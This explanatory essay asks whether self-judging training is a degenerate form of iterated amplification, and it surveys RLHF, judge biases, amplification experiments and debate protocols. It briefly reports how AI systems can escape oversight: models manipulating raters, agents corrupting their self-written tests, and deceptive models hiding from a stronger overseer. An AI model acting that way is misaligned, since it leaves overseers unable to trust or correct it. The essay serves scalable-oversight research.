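# Whether self-judging training is a degenerate form of iterated amplification

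## The problem of training on work that people cannot check

In self-judging training, a language model answers a set of prompts, grades its own answers, and learns from the grades. Developers use it because human grading is slow and costly, and because some of what they want models to do is too difficult for people to grade. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed another approach to the same problem, called iterated amplification. A person works with several copies of a model to answer questions that one copy would answer badly alone, and the model then learns from the answers. The two procedures look similar because both train a model on its own output and neither starts with a ready-made measure of success. The question is whether a model that grades itself is running a stripped-down version of amplification or doing something else.

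The answer matters for safety. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presented amplification as a safety technique for teaching a system goals too complicated for any person to check directly. If self-judging keeps the loop but drops whatever was supposed to make the loop trustworthy, the arguments for amplification do not support self-judging.

The policy is the model in its role of producing answers. The overseer supplies the training signal and can be a person, a model, or a person working with models. A judge is an overseer that scores or ranks answers without producing them. In self-judging training, the current policy also judges its own answers.

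### Where a training signal comes from

A training signal is the feedback a system learns from, such as a label on an example or a reward for an action. Formal machine learning theory usually assumes that such a signal exists and studies how to learn from it, but in practice, as OpenAI pointed out, the signal "has to come from somewhere".

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) classifies tasks by where their training signal can come from. For some tasks, an algorithm can supply it. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a list of numbers is in order, as often as the trainer likes. An algorithm can also supply the signal for board games such as Go, because the rules determine who has won.

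For other tasks no such program exists, but a person can supply the signal by doing the task or by judging an attempt at it. For example, nobody has a formula for driving well, but a passenger can usually recognise a bad driver within minutes.

Other tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that a person can neither do the work nor judge it well. Suppose a model proposes a new transit system for a city. To grade the proposal, a planner would have to forecast demand on every route, estimate decades of maintenance, weigh the needs of different groups of riders and anticipate failures, which is more than any one person can consider at once. Building the system to see how it performs would be far too slow for training, since Christiano and colleagues estimated that each new data point would take ten years.

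Trainers who face a task beyond human scale often use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. For instance, they might use satisfaction ratings from users as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. But a system that optimises satisfaction ratings hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ones. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's Law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

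A task's class depends on who is available to check it and with what tools, so a task can change class. A proof in ordinary prose needs a mathematician to check it, but a program can check the same proof written in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a pipeline that uses this. The model drafts solutions in prose and checks and filters them itself, and the remaining drafts guide a second stage that writes formal proofs. The model's own judgment narrows the search, but only a strict verifier decides whether a proof is correct.

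Tasks also move from checkable to uncheckable, which is more worrying. Someone who can grade a ten-line program may be unable to grade the ten-thousand-line program that a later model writes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) asks more generally how a weak supervisor can oversee a model much smarter than itself. The oversight gap is the difference between what a model can produce and what its overseer can reliably assess.

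### How a judgment becomes training

The best-known way to train on human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions, with 40 contractors as labelers. First, the labelers wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the labelers ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much the labelers would like the answer. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers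 with high scores. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Many reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical recipe for turning scores into probabilities. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a labeler prefers the first is

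$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}.$$

A labeler has a 50% chance of preferring either of two answers with equal scores, and about a 73% chance of preferring an answer that leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores rank answers to the same prompt but don't measure quality on an absolute scale. They are also reliable only for answers similar to the ones the labelers saw, so trainers subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from its starting model.

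This kind of training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that trainers can learn from such pairs without building a separate reward model. For each pair, direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the winning answer more likely and the losing answer less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO still has an implied reward, which is higher the more probable an answer has become relative to the frozen copy. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing methods at tasks such as summarization and dialogue.

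A preference pair doesn't record who picked the preferred response. DPO performs the same computation whether a contractor, a stronger model or the policy itself made the choice, so replacing one overseer with another takes very little engineering. Any difference between good and bad oversight must therefore come from how the pair is produced.

A language model can do the picking. Developers usually prompt it either to compare two answers or to score a single one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did much to make the practice respectable, but it concerns preferences between chat answers, and the same study found failures that matter more for hard tasks. On ten mathematics questions, each shown with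 the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the count to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3. On one elementary problem, GPT-4 found checking harder than solving: it misjudged the answers even though it could solve the problem when asked separately.

Judges also respond to things unrelated to quality. When Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer judges still have this problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites a benchmark on which eight of nine tested judges lapsed into always choosing option A in paired comparisons. A bias towards their own writing would matter most for self-judging, but the 2023 data were too limited to establish whether judges have one. GPT-4 gave itself a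 win rate 10% higher than human raters did, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference.

Distillation means training a single model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger procedure. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, into one model that takes less compute to run. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training more than ten specialist models and then distilling them into one student. The student writes its own text, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the specialists. Because the teacher sets the target, a teacher identical to the student would leave the student unchanged.

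Current practice still roughly follows the classes of 2018. Where an algorithm can check the answer, developers use what *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed function checks the policy's answers and gives a positive reward for a correct one and zero for a wrong one. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another large model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code and a reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Even for science and mathematics questions, its developers preferred a model as the checker, because in their tests it beat a plain automatic maths checker by 2.0% on average. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has the model under training act as its own judge, with only a small set of human annotations, so self-judging is now used outside the laboratory. The company claims that merging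 the two roles makes the scoring highly robust, but this is a developer's assessment of its own method.

### Three answers to the difficulty

Researchers have proposed three ways to train models on work that people cannot check. Christiano and colleagues (2018) proposed amplification, in which a person coordinates several copies of the model to form a stronger overseer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a person to help a weak judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the model judge itself, so that the judge can improve along with the policy. Their concern is much the same as that behind the 2018 proposals. They argue that human preference data may hold a system at human level, and that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. But amplification and debate keep a person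 in the procedure and try to reduce what that person has to judge, whereas a self-judging model grades its own answers without a person.

### External anchors

An external anchor is a source of correction that does not depend on the current model, such as human labels, the rules of a game or a proof checker. One can test for an anchor by changing the model's weights and seeing whether the verdict on a fixed answer can change. A proof checker will return the same verdict, but a model that grades itself may return a different one. Training without any anchor is a closed loop, in which every label, score and critique comes from the model being trained.

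Amplification has an external anchor but no external measure of success. Christiano and colleagues say that nothing outside the procedure defines a good answer, and that the standard is implicit in how the person combines the answers to smaller questions. That person is the anchor, because the model's weights do not determine what the person thinks. Self-judging can also lack an outside objective, but it has no such anchor, so the two methods are not equivalent just because neither has a reward function.

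A check can be independent of the current model and still come from another model. *CARE* (2026) describes a self-improving customer-service system in which a separate frontier model diagnoses the failures of the model in training, and a person approves each new version. *CARE* justifies this design by saying that a model that diagnoses its own failures "would reinforce its own errors", but does not present this as a measured result. The outside model still passes the test above.

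*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents wrote both their strategies and the tests for those strategies. Weaker agents often damaged useful strategies while keeping their easy tests. The paper concludes that reliable improvement needs an acceptance signal that the agent cannot write, observe or directly optimise, which is a stricter standard than the definition of an anchor used here. The frozen reward model in RLHF meets that definition because the policy's weights do not alter its scores, but it would fail the stricter standard because the policy is trained to raise those scores.

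*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that at least one stage of the loop must be anchored outside the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that developers add outside signal ad hoc and that nobody has worked out the minimum rate needed to keep improvement going.

### Degenerate cases

A degenerate case is a limiting case that keeps the form of a procedure but loses the property that made the procedure worth using. The term comes from mathematics, where it is not pejorative. Suppose one corner of a triangle slides towards the opposite side until all three corners lie on one line, at positions 0, 3 and 7. The figure still has three corners and three sides, of lengths 3, 4 and 7, and its angles (0, 0 and 180 degrees) still add up to 180. But it encloses no area, because the two shorter sides together are exactly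 as long as the third, whereas in a proper triangle any two sides together are longer than the third. A right-angled triangle is a special case but not a degenerate one, because it still encloses area.

Amplification also relies on a key assumption that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy, and the model has to learn from that margin. Without the person and the other copies, the overseer is the policy, and if nothing else separates the two, the margin is zero. This is the case for calling self-judging degenerate amplification, but it has at least two weak points. First, in the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, amplification's overseer writes answers for the model to copy, while a self-judging model scores answers it has already written, so it isn't obvious that removing parts of amplification produces self-judging. Second, a model might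 recognise a good answer that it would seldom write, in which case some margin remains even when overseer and policy share every weight.

Whether self-judging counts as degenerate amplification may depend on whether one defines amplification by the person who coordinates the model's copies or by the overseer's advantage over the model. Similarly, mathematicians can often define one family of shapes by several different equations, and these definitions can have different degenerate members.

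## Iterated amplification: an overseer built from a person and copies of the model

In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with help from copies of a model. Christiano and colleagues call the person $H$ and the model $X$, and they write $\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the two working together. $H$ reads a question, asks a copy of $X$ a helpful subquestion, reads the reply, and then asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ answers the original question. Splitting a question this way is called decomposition. $X$ then learns to predict $H$'s final answer from the original question alone.

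A better $X$ makes a better assistant, so the cycle can repeat. If $X_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds, then

$$X_{t+1} = \operatorname{Distill}(\operatorname{Amplify}^H(X_t)).$$

At the start, $X$ answers at random, so $H$ has to answer alone and $X$ begins by learning to imitate $H$ on easy questions. After that, $H$ can give $X$ the easy parts of harder questions, and $H$'s job gradually changes from answering to coordinating.

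$X$ can learn from a reward instead of by imitation. For many important applications, Christiano and colleagues expected to learn a reward function from the composite and train $X$ to maximise it. In a comment printed in Chi Nguyen's summary, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano says he prefers the form of distillation that trains $X$ to maximise the overseer's approval. That version is closer to self-judging, because the overseer scores $X$'s work.

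### The four processes

A person can't answer millions of questions, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, $H'$, to stand in for $H$. Four processes run at the same time:

1. $H$ answers sampled questions with the help of $X$, and the system records every decision in a transcript $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
2. $H'$ learns from the transcripts to predict $H$'s subquestions and final answers.
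3. $H'$ takes $H$'s place and answers many more questions with the help of $X$, which yields pairs $(Q, A)$.
4. $X$ learns from those pairs.

$H'$ has an easier task than $X$ because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But it has to keep learning throughout training, since its inputs include $X$'s answers, which change as $X$ improves. For stability, the composite uses a running average of $X$'s recent weights instead of the latest ones.

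$H$ and $H'$ also see less than $X$ does. Each question concerns a large set of facts, such as every edge in a graph. $X$ reads all of them, while $H$ looks up a few as needed. The researchers chose this setup so that a person could eventually oversee questions about material too long for anyone to read.

### The permutation task by hand

One of the tasks in the 2018 experiments uses permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of items. A permutation $\sigma$ sends $x$ to $\sigma(x)$, and $\sigma^k(x)$ is the result of applying it $k$ times. If $\sigma$ sends 1 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 4, then $\sigma^4(1) = 4$.

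$H$ gets there by halving the exponent:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

For the fourth power this means $\sigma^4(1) = \sigma^2(\sigma^2(1))$. $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^2(1)$ and gets 2, then asks for $\sigma^2(2)$ and gets 4, which is the answer.

Suppose that $X$ gets squares right 98% of the time and that its errors are independent. The composite needs two correct squares, so it gets fourth powers right about 96% of the time ($0.98 \times 0.98 = 0.9604$), slightly below $X$'s accuracy on squares. But if $X$ has not yet learned fourth powers and is guessing among 64 items, it is right less than 2% of the time, so it can learn a lot from the composite's answers.

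$X$ learns one level at a time. $H$ can work out squares and cubes without $X$, by looking up $\sigma$ two or three times, and $X$ learns these first. Powers 4 to 7 break down into squares and cubes, and powers 8 to 15 into powers 4 to 7. The last two levels, powers 16 to 31 and 32 to 63, break down in the same way, and 63 is the highest power in the experiment. The researchers drew questions equally often from each of the five levels, so that $X$ practised the subquestions it would later have to answer.

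Errors also pass from each level to the next. If $X$ stayed at 98% on squares and matched the composite perfectly at every higher level, its accuracy would fall to 92% on eighth powers, 85% on sixteenth powers and 72% on thirty-second powers. Continued training on squares, with targets that are almost always right, prevents this. With 99.9% accuracy on squares, the same calculation gives 98% on thirty-second powers. In the measured curves, as expected, $X$ always scored below the composite on questions of the same depth, and the composite scored slightly below $X$ on questions one level easier.

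### What the 2018 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues ran five such tasks. They used a short hand-written program as $H$ instead of a person, and counted how often training called it.

| Task | How $H$ splits the question | Calls to $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation many times | Halve the exponent and ask twice | 7,000 |
| Find a variable's value in a chain of definitions | Look up its definition, then ask for the variables in it | 6,000 |
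| Sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a graph | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a point | Ask for a point nearer the label, then for that point's label | 20,000 |

For comparison, models trained directly on the correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than direct training. It would need roughly a thousandth as many contributions from an expert as direct training would if the expert had to supply every example.

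Producing the training pairs roughly doubles the computation per question. To produce one pair, the system calls both $X$ and $H'$ between 3 and 10 times, and $X$ then trains on that pair about 10 times, so producing the pairs takes about as much computation as learning from them.

The experiments showed that the loop can be stable, even though $X$ learns from a target that keeps changing and has no external score to learn from. But Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would use. They chose tasks with computable answers so that they could check the results, and they started with a set of questions that already covered every subquestion $H$ would ask. For a realistic task, the designer would have to build that set.

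### Where the correct answers come from

None of the four processes compares $X$'s answers with the truth. $X$ ends up right because of how $H$ splits questions and combines answers, and because of what Christiano and colleagues call primitive questions. The system answers these correctly and immediately, without consulting $X$. In the permutation task, the only primitive questions have the form "What is $\sigma(x)$?"

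Suppose $X$ answers 7 to everything and $H$ has no primitive questions to ask. To find $\sigma^4(1)$, $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^2(1)$ and gets 7, then asks for $\sigma^2(7)$, gets 7 again, and returns 7. $X$ would have given the same answer, so it agrees perfectly with its amplified version and has nothing to learn, even though it is wrong about nearly everything.

Primitive questions break this agreement at the lowest level. $H$ looks up $\sigma(1) = 5$ and $\sigma(5) = 2$, so the composite returns 2 for $\sigma^2(1)$, whereas $X$ would have returned 7. Once $X$ has learned the corrected squares, the composite's fourth powers change too, and the correction then spreads to higher powers.

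If the lookups stayed but $H$ forgot the extra step for odd exponents, the composite would return $\sigma^4(x)$ when asked for $\sigma^5(x)$, and $X$ would learn the wrong answer as readily as the right one. Nothing in training would reveal the mistake, because $H$'s rule is the only definition of a fifth power in the training.

Lookups can also catch some of $X$'s mistakes. In the shortest-path task, $X$ proposes the first step of a route, and $H$ checks that the proposed point is next to the starting point and can reject it if it isn't. $H$ also sometimes draws a neighbouring point at random as a rival to $X$'s proposal, asks $X$ how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. A good first step can therefore enter the training data by chance, even if $X$ would not have proposed it.

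Guarantees are weaker for real tasks. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person might compare two designs for a transit system by asking about usefulness, cost and risks, then splitting each of those into smaller questions. Some of these can be answered by looking things up, such as current ridership, although the figures may be wrong. Others require a value judgment, such as how to trade off immediate costs against distant ones.

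### The key assumption and its ideal limit

Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that coordinated copies of $X$ outperform a single copy by some margin, however small. If ten copies together perform only 10% better than one, the collaboration is very wasteful but still gives $X$ something to learn. They also expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than a human team, because the copies can work one after another and nobody has to manage their incentives or office politics. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite those problems, which Christiano and colleagues take as support for the assumption.

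"Any margin" is slightly too weak a condition, because distillation loses some of the model's ability. In Nguyen's summary, if amplification adds $a$ to that ability and distillation loses $d$, a round helps only when $a > d$. A model that starts at 50 on some scale of ability, gains 10 and loses 4 ends the round at 56. If it loses 12 instead, it ends at 48, and repeating the cycle makes it worse.

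There is some evidence that decomposition can help language models. *Factored cognition*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, describes experiments in which GPT-3 used decomposition to solve toy arithmetic tasks it could not otherwise solve. But arithmetic is an easy test, since people already know how to break it into steps.

The ideal end point of amplification is called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Imagine a person who can put questions to a machine, where the machine answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. The result is an endless tree of people who pass questions down and answers back up. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, where

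$$X = \operatorname{Amplify}^H(X)$$

and another round changes nothing. Reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

Finite training approximates a finite tree. If $H$ consults two copies each time and the first copies are useless, $X$ imitates one person after one round, three after two and 1,023 after ten. But $X$ answers in one go and may learn shortcuts that look nothing like $H$'s decomposition.

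A reader of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) objected that a process like this probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. One example is the model that always answers 7. In a more extreme case, a person passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats the reply, so any set of answers is a fixed point. The permutation task avoids this problem because every chain of subquestions ends in lookups within five levels, but HCH avoids it only if the people in the tree do enough of the work themselves.

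### Can people split hard problems this way?

Assembly lines show that some work splits well. But amplification needs every essential part of a task to be splittable, because one exception may be enough to spoil the whole answer.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a system of agents that each run for one day, start with only concrete arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. He doubts that they could, unless they carried out the steps of some larger program that none of them understood. Christiano replied that the two disagree about how far thinking can be decomposed, and that they should find simple tasks on which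 their intuitions differ and run the experiment.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried to gather such evidence with human participants. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes one set of experiments in which people split questions recursively and another in which people took turns editing a shared workspace. According to the update, the experiments were exploratory and were not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against the idea.

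*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes experiments in which people took ten-minute turns working on mathematics problems. One participant recalled that a problem about primes needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. But the groups did not find the problems easy, and the organisers learned little about why. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reports a further set of experiments. The researcher Wei Dai commented that those results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update. The human experiments therefore leave the key assumption about as uncertain as it was in 2018.

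Cutting a task into pieces may also lose some knowledge, as William Saunders argues in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. People translate a sentence partly by using knowledge that they can't put into words and can use only when they see the whole sentence. Christiano concedes that overseers who see only small pieces would translate worse, but thinks they could learn to use outside help, such as human translators, safely. He is more optimistic about recognising images, where one can break "this is a cat" into claims about its ears, then about lines and angles, and finally about single pixels.

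Hubinger raises a related worry that amplification will fall short of other methods if hard problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. The freedom to learn shortcuts only partly answers this worry, because $X$ learns them from answers the composite has managed to produce.

### The argument that alignment carries over

The safety case for amplification is an argument by induction. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's proposal, illustrates it with a personal assistant. $H$ first trains the assistant by a narrow method such as imitation, so that it does roughly what $H$ would do. $H$ then divides work among many copies, and might ask one to schedule meetings and another to order lunch, before combining the results. Because each copy handles its small job as $H$ would, the group should still be aligned, meaning that it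 tries to do what $H$ wants, while performing better than $H$ could alone.

A second assistant then learns to reproduce what the group does. If the learning method adds no new aims, this assistant is also aligned, and $H$ can use copies of it to train a third. At every step, the overseer is stronger than the model it trains, so $H$ never has to judge a more capable system without help.

The argument requires that distillation and amplification both preserve alignment, and that at least some people can extend their abilities without limit by delegating. Cotra presents these conditions as necessary but probably not sufficient. She also optimistically assumes that the first assistant is nearly as capable as a person. Commenters called this misleading, and in the 2018 experiments $X$ started from random answers.

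Even if every step holds, the conclusion is modest. According to Saunders, it is only that the approach can match the ability of some known machine learning algorithm that lacks the safety property. The resulting system could still misunderstand its user or take a catastrophic action.

Induction over many rounds is also fragile. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through fifty rounds would be about 61%. Supporters answer that errors need not accumulate. Nguyen describes Christiano's hope that a system which partly accepts human correction will become more willing to accept it as training continues. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* expresses a similar hope that the first systems people defer to will work on improving their own alignment, and so need not start out perfectly aligned. If these hopes are right,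 the 99% figure is too pessimistic for later rounds, but neither source measures the effect.

### Objections to the induction

Yudkowsky's most basic objection is that a system built from aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned. He adapts the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese sentences by following written rules. That person can't use the sentences to express a preference about restaurants, because they don't know what the sentences mean. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning workers could carry out a harmful plan if each saw only a small part of it.

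Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argues that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, so the task is to start with weak agents that aren't doing harmful optimization and combine them without introducing it. If the combined system does introduce it, he says, "we're back to square one". ARC, the Alignment Research Center, makes a similar point about analysing neural networks in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. No single neuron can be deceptive, but deception can arise from how neurons interact, so it isn't enough for each one to be harmless.

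Imperfect imitation is another problem. Yudkowsky grants that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but a copy that only looks right to human inspectors may differ in ways they can't detect. He gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Testing whether the program does nothing else is much harder than testing whether it solves the cube.

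Christiano doesn't expect exact imitation either. He wants the stronger overseer to inspect the model's reasoning as well as its answers, perhaps with help from an explanation-generating model that shares its weights. In Hubinger's version of the proposal, the amplified system also checks the model for deception at intervals. He warns that a deceptive model might still be able to hide from a stronger overseer. The oversight margin is therefore needed both to supply $X$ with better answers to learn from and to give the overseer its best chance of finding out what $X$ is doing.

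Using many copies also creates many chances for failure. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong on its subtask, the chance that at least one of 100 copies does so is 63%. Nguyen describes having several copies do each subtask and check one another. With three copies and a majority vote on each subtask, the chance of a failure somewhere in 100 subtasks drops to about 3%, but this takes three times as many copies.

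The vote works only if the copies fail independently, and copies of the same model often won't. An input that fools one copy may fool all three. As a defence, Saunders describes letting each overseer see so little that a harmful message can't get through. Christiano guessed that about $10^8$ possible inputs would probably be safe, roughly the number of two-word phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. With so few inputs, one could record the person's response to each and replace the person with a table. But overseers who see only two words at a time lose the tacit knowledge that comes from seeing a whole task, so restricting inputs to make amplification more secure also makes tasks harder to decompose.

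Yudkowsky also asks what signal would show that the system is improving. He imagines a Go network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. One could train a new network to produce the result of a long run immediately, let that network run on, and repeat. But if the original network settles on mediocre moves, its successors will too, because they have no outside score to show that better moves exist. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects that even people who each have only a short time to think will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face.

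## Debate: a weak judge helped by competing models

Amplification strengthens the overseer by giving a person a team of models. Debate instead tries to make judging easier, by having two models argue in front of a judge who is no stronger than before. Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

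### The game

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training makes each debater better at winning. After training, a user can ask for an opening answer and skip the debate.

Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model. Irving and colleagues favour this because it keeps the sides evenly matched. A much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. In experiments, however, researchers often assign one side a wrong answer to see whether it can win.

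Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge has heard four statements and hasn't compared beaches or prices. But Alice had every reason to raise the best objection to Bali, so her silence is evidence that no better objection exists, though much weaker evidence if she is a weak debater.

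Opposed incentives can help a judge reach a better verdict than it would alone. A single model trained to please the judge benefits from hiding the weak points of its answer, but in a debate the other side has a reason to find them, and the judge only has to assess the point in dispute. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep every later statement consistent with the lie, while the opponent only needs to expose one flaw. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

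### Zooming in on one claim

Their example of a debate about a huge calculation is counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to count them all.

Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to say how it divides between 0–7 and 8–15. She correctly claims four primes for the lower half, which leaves three for the upper half, where there are only two. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second figure. She then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes the last pair, and after one more split Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge notes that 15 is 3 × 5 and gives Bob the win.

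Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but if her total for a range is wrong, her count for at least one half of that range must be wrong too. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a range of about a billion numbers takes thirty splits. The judge still only has to add pairs of numbers and, at the end, test whether one number is prime.

### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory a computer needs grows with the length of the question. P contains the yes-or-no problems a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the problems where a program can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is much harder. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however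 long it takes. One example is counting the primes in an enormous range, because a program can test the numbers one by one and remember only the running count.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$, which reads a question $q$ and any statements about it and returns yes or no.

| Who helps the judge | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $H(q)$ | P |
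| One model, which supplies $x$ | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Alice, who supplies $x$, and Bob, who replies with $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Both, for polynomially many turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

The third condition means that Alice has some statement $x$ after which the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. The last row is the theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof starts from a known result in complexity theory, that every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating chain of "there exists" and "for all" ending in a polynomial-time check. Each "there exists" is then a move by Alice, and each "for all" is a move by Bob.

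PSPACE can also be defined by recursion, which matches how amplification splits questions into subquestions, so in theory debate and amplification have similar power. But debate doesn't need a person who can think of the right subquestions. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, two moves are enough to find the best of a thousand, because Bob will name a better destination than his opponent did if one exists. An amplification tree that compares destinations in pairs needs about ten levels.

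Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. Optimal play may require unlimited computation, and the theorem lets the designer choose the judge, but nobody can choose how people reason.

### Cheaper debaters and shorter reading

In the prime example, Bob has to know which half is wrong, and for a large enough range no real model could work that out. Limits on computation could therefore hurt the honest side more than the dishonest one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that address this. The honest debater needs only polynomial computation, not much more than it would take to solve the problem, and is still more likely to win against an opponent with unlimited computation. Repeating the debate makes the honest side nearly certain to win.

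The judge in these protocols consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. If a model drafts a long contract, a human rater might read only a few sentences, and the number would not grow with the contract's length. The protocols also work when human judgments vary randomly. The original method for debating a simulation could not handle randomness, because Alice could choose chance events that each looked plausible but together led to a very unlikely result. The main condition is that the models can write out their reasoning in steps that a careful person could check, given enough time.

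Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They use cross-examination, in which Alice writes out an entire computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the computation is a circuit of $m$ logic gates, the judge reads at most

$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits, which cover the number of the disputed gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a million gates that is about 23 bits.

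Their main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a short hint added for each input length, and it contains exactly the problems that efficient debates can decide. The judge therefore needs to read very little to decide any of these problems. But the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it counts the bits the judge reads, not the time the judge spends. Anyone can check a logic gate at once, while one step of a legal argument might take an expert an afternoon.

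### Arguments too long to refute

If Bob has good evidence that Alice's total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the error, Alice can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The 2023 protocols avoid this risk only where the honest debater can work through the whole problem. Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, is meant to reduce it in other cases.

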